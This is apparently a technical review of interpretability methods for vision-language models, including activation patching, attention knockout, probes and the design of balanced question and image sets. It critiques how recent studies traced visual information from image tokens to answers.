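*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used noise to study why VLMs report objects that are not in the picture. The researchers added Gaussian noise to every image token, with three times the standard deviation of the original values. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell to about 50% in all five models. They then restored one attention or MLP block at a time from the normal run. A block that helps the model process ordinary pictures could score well in this test, even if it carries no information about the object in question.

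They also found that some blocks pushed the model towards the correct answer when it had originally answered correctly, but towards the wrong answer when it had originally reported an absent object. The donor activations come from the model's normal run, so restoring them tends to restore the model's original answer, whether right or wrong.

Noise can also inflate the restoration score. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of a text-only model, found that noise produced repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense in six of ten test cases. A patch then raises the score even if it only makes the output coherent again. The study's main findings held when it replaced the noise with neutral words, so noise does not always lead to wrong conclusions.

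Noise does not always change the answer. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, studied requests that are safe with one picture and unsafe with another, such as "Can I cross now?" with a green or red traffic light. Three VLMs judged a total of 66 picture pairs correctly. Adding noise to the image tokens of the unsafe picture can hide a red light, for example, without providing evidence of a green one, and it changed the verdict to "safe" in only 28 of the pairs.

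A blank image is still a possible picture, but a black one suggests the answer "black" to a question about colour. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* compares noise with black and white images in an experiment that tests whether question tokens alone contain enough visual information to answer. For recognising objects in photographs, accuracy was 81.9% with noise and 91.7% with either blank image. For questions about position, accuracy differed by less than two points. *Where To Look?* (2026) also found that measured causal effects can depend on whether the corruption is diffusion noise or blur.

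### Semantic pairs and local edits

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced noise with semantic image pairs, each made of two real photographs whose labels differ in one respect. One pair shows a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Other pairs differ in an object's state or a person's facial expression. The questions name both possible answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For comparison, they also corrupted the text by replacing both options with options from another question.

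Golovanevsky and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP, an older model in which text tokens receive image information through separate cross-attention layers. With semantic pairs, MLPs in the middle layers had large effects, whereas with noise, only the last MLP layer stood out. They consider the result from semantic pairs more reliable, partly because earlier work on text models also found middle layers important, but agreement with an expected result is weak evidence for a method. A further test provides better evidence. They made the second picture by changing part of the first with Stable Diffusion, and the results resembled those from the photograph pairs even though the two methods have different side effects.

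Golovanevsky and colleagues also found one attention head in BLIP and seven in LLaVA that had large effects on every task, whether the researchers changed the picture or the text. The BLIP head linked words to the matching parts of the picture. The LLaVA heads mainly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive very high attention. These descriptions come from attention maps, which show where a head attends but not what it does with the information.

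Two photographs of animals on grass still differ in many ways, and a patch copies the effects of the background as well as the animal. A farmyard may favour "goat" regardless of the animal, although the researchers argue that image encoders recognise objects reliably despite changes in background. Image tokens also do not line up, because the puppy's head may be where the other photograph shows only grass. It is therefore safer to patch all the image tokens together, or text positions, than individual parts of the picture.

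Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, edited only the part of a photograph that a question was about. They started with yes/no questions from GQA, a dataset with labelled objects, attributes and relations. They used GPT-4o to propose a change, such as red to green, then one tool to outline the relevant region and another to repaint it. They discarded about 10% of the pictures because the edit had failed or changed something else, and kept only questions for which the edit reversed a correct answer, such as "yes" to "Is the object red?"

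In both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, patching image tokens mattered most in the first few layers, and patching question tokens mattered more later. Information about objects became linked to the text in roughly layers 5–10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9–15. These differences may reflect the edits as well as the models, because changing who is holding what alters more of a picture than changing the colour of a shirt. Activations were also always patched from the original picture into the edited one, so the patch removed traces of editing along with the new colour. Repainting the object in the original picture in its own colour would put similar traces in both pictures.

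V-SEAM also identifies helpful and harmful attention heads by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's accuracy on the GQA questions from 84.7% to 89.5%. The researchers chose the heads using the same questions, so some of this gain could come from picking heads that happen to suit those questions. On POPE, a different benchmark, the same changes raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 points.

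Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made their edits more strictly local. Their image editor had also changed pixels outside the intended region, so they copied only the edited region into the original picture, leaving the rest identical. This region covered less than 2.7% of the picture in half of the pairs. Both pictures in a pair produced the same grid of image tokens.

It is also possible to keep the picture and change only the prompt, as *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does with pictures of recoloured objects.

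### Two routes from the picture to the answer

Salazar and colleagues used patching to find out how visual information reaches the final token. On the direct route, the final token attends to the image tokens. On the text route, the visual information passes first to the question tokens and then to the final token.

They compared three tasks:

- Recognition: "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
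- Spatial relations: "Where is the circle in relation to the square?"
- Localisation: "Where is the circle in the image?"

For each task, the researchers generated 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a white background. The two pictures in a recognition pair differed only in the shape, and those in a localisation pair only in its position. For relations, the outer of two shapes moved to a different side of the central one. The researchers also used photographs. Recognition pairs combined one question, such as "What is the person holding?", with photographs of different objects. For the other two tasks, they mirrored the photograph, which swapped left and right. They kept a pair only if the model answered correctly for both pictures. The main results come from the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

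In the first test, they ran the model on one picture but replaced the states of the question tokens at every layer with those from the other picture. The image tokens still reflected the first picture. The model's answer therefore showed which set of tokens it followed:

| Task | Pictures | Followed image tokens | Followed question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 96.7% | 3.3% |
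| Relations | Shapes | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | Photographs | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | Shapes | 100% | 0% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time gave the same result in more detail. For recognition, the image tokens continued to determine the answer deep into the network, and patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, the effect moved from the image tokens in the early layers to the question tokens in the middle layers and then to the final token. Versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters used the same main route for each task.

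The switch in localisation is harder to explain. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model must first use the question to find the right object among the others in a photograph, while a picture with a single shape requires no search. But the two sets of pairs also differed in other ways. The shapes moved among four positions, whereas mirroring a photograph tested only left against right and changed the whole scene. Adding more shapes to the generated pictures would test the explanation directly. LLaVA-1.5 did not switch, and used the text route for localisation with both kinds of picture.

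The form of the question can also change the route information takes through the model. Salazar and colleagues first asked for a one-word answer, then repeated the recognition task with the possible answers listed in the prompt. Patching the question tokens in the middle layers now often changed the answer. Accuracy stayed at 100% for shapes and rose from 97.9% to 100% for photographs, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the change. Perhaps the model compares each listed word with the picture at that word's position.

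Rewording the question without listing answers did not have this effect. With shapes, the model's answer followed the image tokens in every recognition test, whether the prompt was "Which object is shown in the image?" or "Identify the shape of the object in the image." For relations and localisation, listing the answers changed the size of the effects but not the main route.

### Blocking a route the model normally uses

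If recognition depends on the direct route, blocking that route should make the model worse at it. Salazar and colleagues tested this with attention knockout at every layer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Pictures | Final token cannot attend to image | Question cannot attend to image | Final token cannot attend to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
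| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Shapes | 0 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | Shapes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Localisation | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking the direct route had almost no effect on recognition. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model uses the text route instead. To test whether that route is sufficient, they gave the model a picture of pure noise and replaced the states of the question tokens with those from a run with the real picture. The model then correctly answered 100% of the recognition questions about shapes and 81.9% of those about photographs. The question tokens therefore contain enough information to identify the object, although the model ignores them when the image tokens provide a different answer.

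The localisation result in this experiment depends on the choice of measure. With shapes, the model picked the correct position among "top", "bottom", "left" and "right" every time, but the restoration score was only 0.08. Across the full vocabulary, the model's preferred word was "center" for 399 of the 400 pictures. The question tokens distinguished the four positions, even though the model would almost never have given one of them as its answer.

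Patching between two real pictures tests which states the answer depends on when both routes are available, and is the best guide to what the model normally uses. The other two experiments test what the model could use. A knockout tests whether the model can answer correctly without a route, and patching into a noise picture tests whether one set of states is enough on its own.

However, the evidence for a fallback has a gap, because Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked the chat template's special tokens, some of which sit between the question and the final token. Visual information could reach the final token through these tokens in a normal run. Blocking attention from the final token to the image would then leave the usual route open, and the model would not need a fallback. The researchers mention this possibility to explain why blocking the final token from the question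 has so little effect. Repeating the patching test with the direct route blocked would help settle this, because if the answer then followed the question tokens, the model would have switched routes.

LLaVA-1.5's patching results for recognition resembled Qwen's, but when its question tokens could not attend to the image, accuracy on shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without a picture. This may be because patching detects only information that differs within a pair, and both pictures in a recognition pair have the shape in the same place. If LLaVA stores that location in the question tokens, copying them from one run to the other changes nothing, but blocking their access to the image removes the location. Blocking attention may also disrupt the question tokens in some more general way.

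### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies of LLaVA reached opposite conclusions about these routes. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, concluded that the final token extracts information about an object directly from the image tokens. They asked the model 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started its answer with "It is a".

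First, they replaced the image tokens that showed the object, along with their immediate neighbours, with an average token. This made 86.7% of LLaVA-1.5's previously correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens changed none. Information about the object was therefore concentrated where the object appeared. They then left these tokens intact but blocked the final token from attending to them. Performance fell to 82% of its original level when they blocked attention in the middle to late layers, and to 67% when they blocked it in every layer.

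In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues concluded that image information reaches the final token through the question tokens. They blocked attention between chosen tokens in four LLaVA models, nine layers at a time, and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered this probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers. For four of the six question types, a second drop of about 21% appeared around layer 10. The first drop came mainly from blocking attention to image tokens outside the relevant objects, and the second from blocking attention to the objects themselves. Blocking the final token from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, whereas blocking it from attending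 to the image usually had little effect.

The studies used different questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object without listing options, and Salazar and colleagues found the direct route for questions of that kind. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list two possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and a fourth requires a yes or no. Listing options shifts recognition towards the text route, which questions about relations use with or without options. Zhang and colleagues saw a little direct flow for only one type, open questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

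The designs also made some findings more likely than others. Neo and colleagues never blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, so they could not have measured the text route. Performance was still 67% after their strongest block, which suggests that some information took another path. Zhang and colleagues blocked only nine layers at a time, so the final token might have attended to the image in the other layers.

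The answer format also affects the size of the drop. In LLaVA-1.5, Salazar and colleagues found that blocking the direct route lowered the shape-recognition score by only half a point, much less than the loss in Neo and colleagues' experiment. But their test took the highest-scoring of four shape names as the answer, whereas Neo and colleagues' model had to produce the right word from its whole vocabulary. Even weak information may be enough to choose among four options.

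Yes/no questions seem to favour the text route too. In the safety study by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, patching worked best at the edited part of the picture in early layers, at the text after the image in middle layers and at the final token in late layers. The sequence was the same for a simple question about the same picture, such as "Is the traffic light red?", which names a possible answer much as a list of options does. However, the text after the image included chat-template tokens as well as the words of the request, so the result does not show that the words alone carry the information.

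### Components that duplicate one another

The distinction between what a model uses and what it could use also applies to individual components. Suppose two attention heads each carry enough information to answer a question. Patching either head into a run with a noise picture restores the answer completely, so each gets a score of 1. Patching both also gives 1, not 2. Removing only one head from a normal run does not change the answer.

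In the hallucination study, Liu and colleagues found a great deal of such overlap. When they restored groups of blocks together, the joint effect was on average only 32% of the sum of the blocks' separate effects. Scores for single components should therefore not be added up as shares of the answer.

Testing components one at a time can also make them seem unimportant. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, patching single heads in the image encoder had weak effects, but patching whole layers showed that the encoder mattered. The information was probably spread over many heads and image tokens.

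### Testing whether one position passes information to another

If patching works at the image tokens in early layers and at the question tokens in later ones, the information may have moved from the image tokens to the question tokens, or both sets may have received it separately. Niu and colleagues tested for such a transfer with two interventions in one run.

They asked for the value of a bar in a chart with several series, such as blue bars and red bars. In the second chart of each pair, they swapped two legend entries so that the series name in the question referred to a different bar. Patching the legend's image tokens restored the original answer best in early layers. In the middle layers, patching the series name in the question worked instead.

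The researchers then ran the model on the second chart and restored the legend's image tokens at an early layer, which moved the answer towards that of the first chart. At a deeper layer of the same run, they reset the series name in the question to its state from the unpatched run on the second chart. This weakened the effect of restoring the legend much more than resetting control positions did, so at least part of the legend's effect passed through the series name. Niu and colleagues chose the layers on 100 questions and ran the test on 400 others, with no charts in common. They included only charts that both models read correctly, so the route may be different when a model makes a mistake.

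## Building the question set: wording, format and answer options

Listing the possible answers in a prompt can change how visual information reaches the final token, even when the picture and the correct answer stay the same. A difference in activations between two kinds of question may therefore come from the way the researcher asked them. A question has at least eight features besides its meaning that can act as confounds:

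| Feature | To hold it fixed | To vary it independently |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Use sentence frames with equal numbers of tokens | Add an irrelevant clause to half the questions of each type |
| Vocabulary | Change as few words as possible between types | Write several paraphrases of every question |
| Named objects | Ask every type of question about the same object | Use each object equally often with each type |
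| Answer type | Recast every question as yes/no | Ask each question in open-ended and yes/no form |
| Answer word | Compare only inputs with the same correct answer | Make each answer equally common for each type |
| Option order | Use one order throughout | Rotate the options so that each gets every letter equally often |
| Instruction suffix | Use one suffix throughout | Combine every suffix with every question type |
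| Response length | Record before the response begins, or force the same response | Ask for short and long responses to each type |

### Counting and colour questions with the same answers

Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons that distinguish counting from colour questions. The pictures show two or three mugs on a table, either all red or all blue. Each picture gets four yes/no questions, such as "Are the mugs two in number?" and "Are the mugs red in colour?" The correct answers are:

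| Picture | Two in number? | Three in number? | Red in colour? | Blue in colour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red mugs | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two blue mugs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Three red mugs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three blue mugs | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Every question has two paraphrases. For counting questions, they are "Looking at the mugs, is their number two?" and "Are there exactly two mugs?" For colour questions, they are "Looking at the mugs, is their colour red?" and "Are there only red mugs?" With 50 pictures of each kind, this makes 200 pictures × 4 questions × 3 wordings = 2,400 inputs. Half are counting questions, and "yes" is correct for half of each type. Both proportions also hold within every picture and every wording.

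At the final token, the researcher can now compare counting questions with colour questions that have the same pictures, the same answers and almost the same words. A neuron that promotes numbers as answers, or responds to the words "how many", no longer looks like a counting neuron. A neuron that responds to the word "number" could still be mistaken for one, so the researcher can select neurons on the first two wordings and test them on the third, which contains neither "number" nor "colour".

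The words "two" and "red" are harder to remove, because a yes/no question has to contain a candidate answer. For pictures of two red mugs, "Are the red mugs two in number?" and "Are the two mugs red in colour?" both include the two words, and the answer to both is "yes".

The set also helps distinguish neurons that respond to the picture from neurons that respond to the question. A neuron that responds to two mugs in the picture is active whichever number the question mentions, while a neuron that responds to the word "two" is active whichever picture the model receives. A neuron that promotes "yes" is active only when the picture and the question agree. Asking "Are the mugs two in number?" about a picture of two red mugs and then about a picture of three red mugs gives a counterfactual pair for activation patching.

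However, the answer here is "yes" exactly when the text agrees with the picture. To separate the two, the researcher can in half the prompts ask for "1" if the statement is true and "0" if it is false, and reverse the code in the other half.

The model only has to check a proposed number, so the question set provides little evidence about how it produces a number in answer to "How many?" If the image comes before the question under a causal mask, the activations at the image tokens are identical for all 12 questions about a picture, so they can't be used to compare those questions.

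Keeping only the questions the model answers correctly could unbalance the set. Researchers can avoid this by dropping all the questions about a picture if the model gets any of them wrong, but the results then apply only to pictures for which the model answers every question correctly.

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, made similar conversions for real photographs. They used GPT-5.1 to recast about 10,000 GQA questions in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice form. They wrote separate instructions for questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no". The "no" instructions were to replace the correct answer with a clearly wrong one but keep the object. People who checked a sample of conversions from open-ended to yes/no found the answer correct in 96.5% and the object unchanged in 96.9%. An example of a failure is turning "What color is the cake?" into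 "Is the candy purple?" A researcher with a few hundred questions can find such errors by reading them all.

The form of the question considerably changed how Qwen2.5-VL distributed attention over the image. Fan and colleagues estimated the attention from the response to each part of the image, combining attention across layers. The region relevant to the question received 19% with open-ended questions, about 12% with yes/no questions and 13% with multiple choice. The difference appeared in the middle layers. Changing the form of the question changed attention about three times as much as changing the instruction after it. Comparing open-ended counting questions with yes/no colour questions would therefore mix the effect of the question's form with the effect of the task.

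Fan and colleagues call this shift in attention the principal cause of the errors that appear when a question's form changes. But directing attention back to the relevant region raised accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.9 points. The three models they tested on GQA lost more than 15% of their correct open-ended answers when the questions were put in other forms, so other causes probably matter too.

### Paraphrases

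*PARC* (2025) distinguishes reformulations, which keep the correct answer, from semantic changes, such as adding "not" or substituting an antonym, which alter it. Only reformulations are paraphrases. Language models can write many of them. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote ten for each question.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses eight ways of asking for an object's colour, including "Identify the color of the {object}." In its three main models, the result matched that of the first wording 93.9% of the time on average. InternVL-26B was less stable, answering according to the picture only 55–57% of the time when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", but more than 76% of the time with the other wordings. Those two wordings also invite a different response, since "Can you tell me" is literally a yes/no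 question and "Describe" asks for a description.

When the same study changed "larger" to "smaller" in questions about size, agreement with answers to the original wording fell to 48–54%. A model that responded consistently to the new word would have agreed almost always if the scoring allowed for the reversal, and almost never if it did not.

The kind of rewording also affects how often answers change. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical VLMs, replacing individual words changed 6–8% of answers, while switching between asking about presence and asking about absence changed 25–35%, even though the meaning stayed the same.

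Stable accuracy can hide such changes. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed between 3% and 38% of answers about breast density, depending on the model, mostly from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy never changed by more than 5.4 points. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports similar results for pathology slides, where 8–23% of answers changed with no detectable change in accuracy. Researchers should therefore compare the answers to each item before treating two wordings as interchangeable.

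Paraphrases that add detail are riskier. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 add visual or spatial details to 1,000 questions without changing the answer. On yes/no and number questions, accuracy fell in 17 of 18 combinations of model and rewording, by up to 13%. Besides making the questions longer, the details added new words and objects and sometimes made the questions ambiguous. Adding an equally long clause with no visual content would help show whether length alone lowered accuracy.

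Paraphrases also show at which layers activations depend on wording. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to read a dog's breed from the final token of LLaVA-1.5. Every training input had the same question, "Does this image show an animal?" They then tested the probes on new pictures with slightly different prompts:

- Replacing "image" with "picture" or "show" with "feature" made little difference in layers 1–4. Accuracy then dropped, by about 40% at layer 13 when they changed the verb, and recovered in later layers.
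- Replacing "animal" with "plane", which changed the answer to "no", lowered accuracy in the later layers too.
- Asking for "1" or "0" instead of "yes" or "no" gave accuracy that rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fell.

Yu and Lee conclude that the model takes in the wording in layers 5–11, reaches a decision in layers 12–15 and then prepares the answer word. The evidence for a decision stage is indirect, because the probes predict the breed, which the model doesn't need to answer the question. Probe accuracy may also drop while the breed is still readable, because a new verb could shift all the activations in a way that was absent from the probe's training data. Training a probe on several wordings and testing it on another would show whether some direction for the breed works across them.

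In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), LLaVA-OneVision's early layers likewise depended more on exact wording than its deeper layers, where paraphrases became more alike. Patching results may be less sensitive to wording, since the main routes Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL stayed the same with four more paraphrases per task.

In a significance test, paraphrases of one question about one picture should be averaged first, like image tokens from the same picture.

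### Mirage Probes

Paraphrases can also supply pairs of questions that match in meaning but lead the model to behave differently. Ben-Levi and colleagues used such pairs to study "mirages", cases where a VLM answers as if it could see a picture that is missing. They wanted to know whether activations reveal the same behaviour when the picture is present.

GPT-4o-mini wrote four paraphrases of each question, and the VLM answered all five versions with and without the picture. A response counted as "mirage" if it stayed much the same without the picture, and as "non-mirage" if the model expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer without it. When responses to different versions of a question received both labels, the researchers paired one response of each kind. This gave 738 responses for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and 164 for the much smaller Ovis2.5.

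They trained probes on these pairs and tested them on responses from the wider, unmatched set. A linear probe used the activations from the run with the picture. A "difference probe" used those activations minus the ones from the run without the picture. For comparison, a text baseline predicted the label from the words and word pairs in the response. These are the results for the residual stream, where guessing would score 50%:

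| Model and benchmark | Linear probe | Difference probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

The difference probes' strong results may reflect a shortcut, because the probes used both of the runs that determined the label. If each run contained its own response, a "non-mirage" example would usually pair an answer with a statement that the picture is missing, while a "mirage" example would pair two nearly identical answers. The probe could then succeed by detecting whether the two responses were alike, which is largely how the researchers defined the label. The paper does not specify which response the run without the picture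 contained. Using the same response text in both runs would remove this shortcut.

The text baseline is not a fair comparison for these probes because it was given only one response. A classifier given both would probably score almost 100%.

The linear probes avoid this problem, but most of their activations were averaged over the response text, which differed between the two classes. The probes did not beat the text baseline in every result, although Ben-Levi and colleagues say they did and argue from this that the probes detect more than wording. For Ovis2.5 on MedXpertQA, a linear probe on MLP outputs scored 63.3%, below the baseline's 66.7%, although there were only 18 training responses. The baseline also only counts words, so a probe could beat it by using word order or meaning in the response that word counts miss. Recording activations at the final input token, before the response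 begins, would remove the effect of differences in the response.

Paraphrases may also differ in how often they end up in the "non-mirage" class. One that mentions "the image" may lead the model to respond that there isn't one, and so end up in that class more often. Predicting the label from the question's wording would test this.

VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, gave the highest accuracy with linear probes. To explain this, Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one where the model answers from the text alone and another where it forms a false internal picture. They think the second kind is more common in VQA-RAD. They tried to separate the two by training only on questions that seemed to require a picture, but this did not raise accuracy. The answer format could also explain the result, because VQA-RAD has free-form and yes/no questions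 while the other two benchmarks are multiple choice.

### Option order

Multiple-choice questions label each answer with a letter. In the mammography study, shuffling the options changed answers far more often than rewording the question did. The correct answers can also be unevenly distributed across the letters. On one pathology benchmark in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, always choosing the most common correct letter scores 40.7%.

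Keeping the answer options in the same order throughout ties each answer to a letter. If "red" is always option A, a neuron that promotes "A" at the final token looks like a neuron for red. With four options, the researcher can ask each question four times, moving every option along one place each time and the last option to the front. Each answer then appears once with each letter, so averaging over the four versions removes a simple bias toward a letter.

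### Direction patching with seven instructions

An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" changes both the prompt's wording and the response that follows. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested how such instructions affect the influence of an object's location on the answer. Wang and Xu showed photographs to ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and asked, "In which quadrant is the [object]?" The options were always A for top-left, B for top-right, C for bottom-left and D for bottom-right.

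Their method, direction patching, adds an average difference between two groups of inputs instead of copying activations from one run. Let C(q) be the average residual-stream vector at the object word when the object is in quadrant q. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vector h with

h + α[C(target) − C(source)],

where "source" is the object's real quadrant and "target" is one of the other three. They divided the questions into five parts and always calculated the averages from four parts and applied them to the fifth, so no question contributed to its own direction.

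They then checked which of the letters A–D scored highest as the next token. The effect is the share of cases in which the target's letter scored highest, minus the same share after adding a random vector of equal length. An effect of 0.156 means the target's letter scored highest 15.6 percentage points more often than with a random vector.

The researchers usually set α to 5, which shifts the activation by five times the average difference between quadrants. When they compared strengths, α = 1 gave effects of no more than 0.053 in any model. The larger effects show what happens when the direction is amplified, and may exaggerate its role in a normal run.

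There were seven instructions. The table shows the largest effects in five of the models for "Answer with only the letter", "Let's think step by step", and an instruction to describe where the object is and then give only the letter:

| Model | Letter only | Step by step | Describe location, then letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.136 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.168 | 0.042 | 0.153 |
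| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 0.236 | 0 | 0.164 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.168 | 0.006 | 0.103 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.325 | 0 | 0.403 |

With the letter-only instruction, all ten models showed an effect, mostly in the middle layers. Adding a direction for the wrong axis, or the right direction at another word, had almost no effect. With the step-by-step instruction, the effect was at most 0.006 in eight of the ten models.

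The instruction came after the object word, so the activation at that word is the same for all seven instructions. Any difference must come from how later tokens use that activation.

The measurement may explain much of the drop. A model about to reason step by step will probably begin with a word such as "The" or "To", so comparing the scores of four letters at that point reveals little about its eventual answer. An effect of exactly zero suggests that the same letter nearly always had the highest score, whichever vector the researchers added. The scores still moved in the expected direction. In InternVL3, the score of the target's letter rose by 0.42 more than with a random vector, compared with 1.85 under the letter-only instruction.

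Wang and Xu interpret the third column as evidence that visual descriptions keep open a route that abstract reasoning closes. But their two visual instructions also end by asking for only the letter, so the models may have been ready to give a letter at once. Adding "Then answer with only the letter" to the step-by-step instruction would help distinguish between these explanations. The paper also reports that the visual instruction made the effect in Janus-Pro 5.8 times as large, but this compares the instructions at the layer where the visual one worked best. Comparing each at its own best layer gives 0.403 against 0.325.

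### Later positions and the answer step

Wang and Xu tried several ways to find an effect that the first measurement had missed. When they added the same direction at the final input token instead of the object word, the effect often reappeared in deeper layers. On questions from GQA, the step-by-step instruction had no effect on InternVL3 at the object word but an effect of 0.148 at the final token. Janus-Pro and the three versions of Gemma 3 did not clearly show this pattern, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the larger InternVL3 did.

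They also let three models write out their reasoning and applied the patch just before the answer letter. At layer 16, this raised the target letter's score in all three models. The target letter scored highest 12.5 percentage points more often in LLaVA-OneVision, but the rate barely changed in Qwen2.5-VL (1.1 points) or InternVL3 (−0.5). By then, the model may already have written where the object is, and could copy the answer from its own text.

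Complete responses provide the most direct test of whether an activation affects the final answer. Under the step-by-step instruction, patching the object word made LLaVA-OneVision choose the target quadrant 11.7 points more often than a random vector did. The larger InternVL3 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed differences of 6 to 7 points. All three had shown almost no effect at the first response token, so a near-zero result there does not mean that the final answer is independent of the activation.

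Because each quadrant is always paired with the same letter, the direction could represent either "top-left" or "A". The object word comes before the options, so its activation cannot depend on the letters in that prompt. But the model might have learned in training that lists of quadrants usually begin with top-left, as this one does, and so associate top-left with "A" before the options appear.

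This is a greater concern at the final token. With α = 10, three models had their largest effects at the end of the network, including 0.84 in Qwen2.5-VL at layer 28 of 28. Few or no layers remain after that point to match quadrants to letters, so the direction probably acts on the letter scores almost directly. On GQA, with half the strength, the effect at the same layer was about zero. Shuffling the options would test both positions. If the direction represents a location, it should favour whichever letter stands for that quadrant in the current prompt.

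### Response format and length

A model that reasons before answering also writes more, which gives it more chances to use the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, used attention knockout to study this in a Qwen2.5-VL model with 32 billion parameters. They compared three formats:

- a direct answer
- step-by-step reasoning of up to 120 words, followed by the answer
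- the same step-by-step instruction, with the response forced to begin "Answer:" so that the model answered immediately.

The researchers let the question tokens attend to the image but blocked the response tokens from doing so. In their first tests, this lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points when the model used step-by-step reasoning to count objects in generated pictures. In a matched comparison on new pictures, accuracy didn't fall for direct and immediate answers. The pattern was the same for counting objects in photographs. The instruction's wording alone therefore doesn't make the model depend on the image during its response.

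Osaka and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of response length, because only the step-by-step responses were long. Having the model write an equally long but irrelevant passage before answering would help separate the two.

The researchers did match text length in a related experiment. The model first had to say which quadrant contained a particular object, and then how many objects of a given colour were in that quadrant. The researchers wrote the first reply themselves, in two versions of 95 tokens each. One listed the colours and shapes of the objects, and the other replaced each colour with the word "visible". Blocking the image during the second response barely affected accuracy when the text included the colours, but lowered it when the text left them out, so the text's content mattered more than its length.

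The same was true of text that the model wrote. Blocking the image just before the model first named a relevant colour lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but blocking it after the model had stated enough to determine the answer did not lower accuracy on average. Replacing the image's stored keys and values with those from a picture with a different count moved answers towards the new count if done before the colours appeared in the text, but not afterwards. Recording or patching activations at a fixed position, such as the 40th response token, would therefore mix responses at different stages, so it is better to choose the position by what the model has written so far.

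However, forcing the same text does not make the activations the same. Osaka and colleagues replayed the first 64 tokens of responses with the question tokens either able or unable to attend to the image. When the replayed text came from normal runs, blocking the image for the rest of the response lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% if the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80% to 66% if they had not.

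## Building images in which properties vary independently

Moving an object in a photograph is much harder than rewording a question about it. In a computer-generated scene, the researcher decides where everything goes and what it looks like, so properties that usually occur together can vary separately.

### Every combination of properties

A factorial design includes every combination of the chosen properties. Suppose each picture shows one object beside a grey cylinder. The object is a cube or a sphere, brown or red, large or small, and on the left or right of the cylinder, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Rendering all 16 under ten lighting and camera settings gives 160 pictures.

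A program draws each picture from a short description, such as "cube, brown, large, left". A second program can use the same description to fill in question templates and look up the answers, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. With one question per property, the set has 640 questions.

Of the 80 pictures of cubes, 40 show brown cubes and 40 show red ones, so a probe that reads only colour scores 50% on shape. The set also contains counterfactual pairs. Each combination differs from four others in exactly one property, which gives 32 pairs for each lighting and camera setting, or 320 in total.

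The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of properties, and eight properties with four values each have 65,536 combinations. With that many, researchers can choose each property's value at random for every picture, which makes the properties nearly independent in a large set. They should check for independence again if they discard any pictures. For instance, dropping scenes in which one object hides another probably removes more large objects than small ones.

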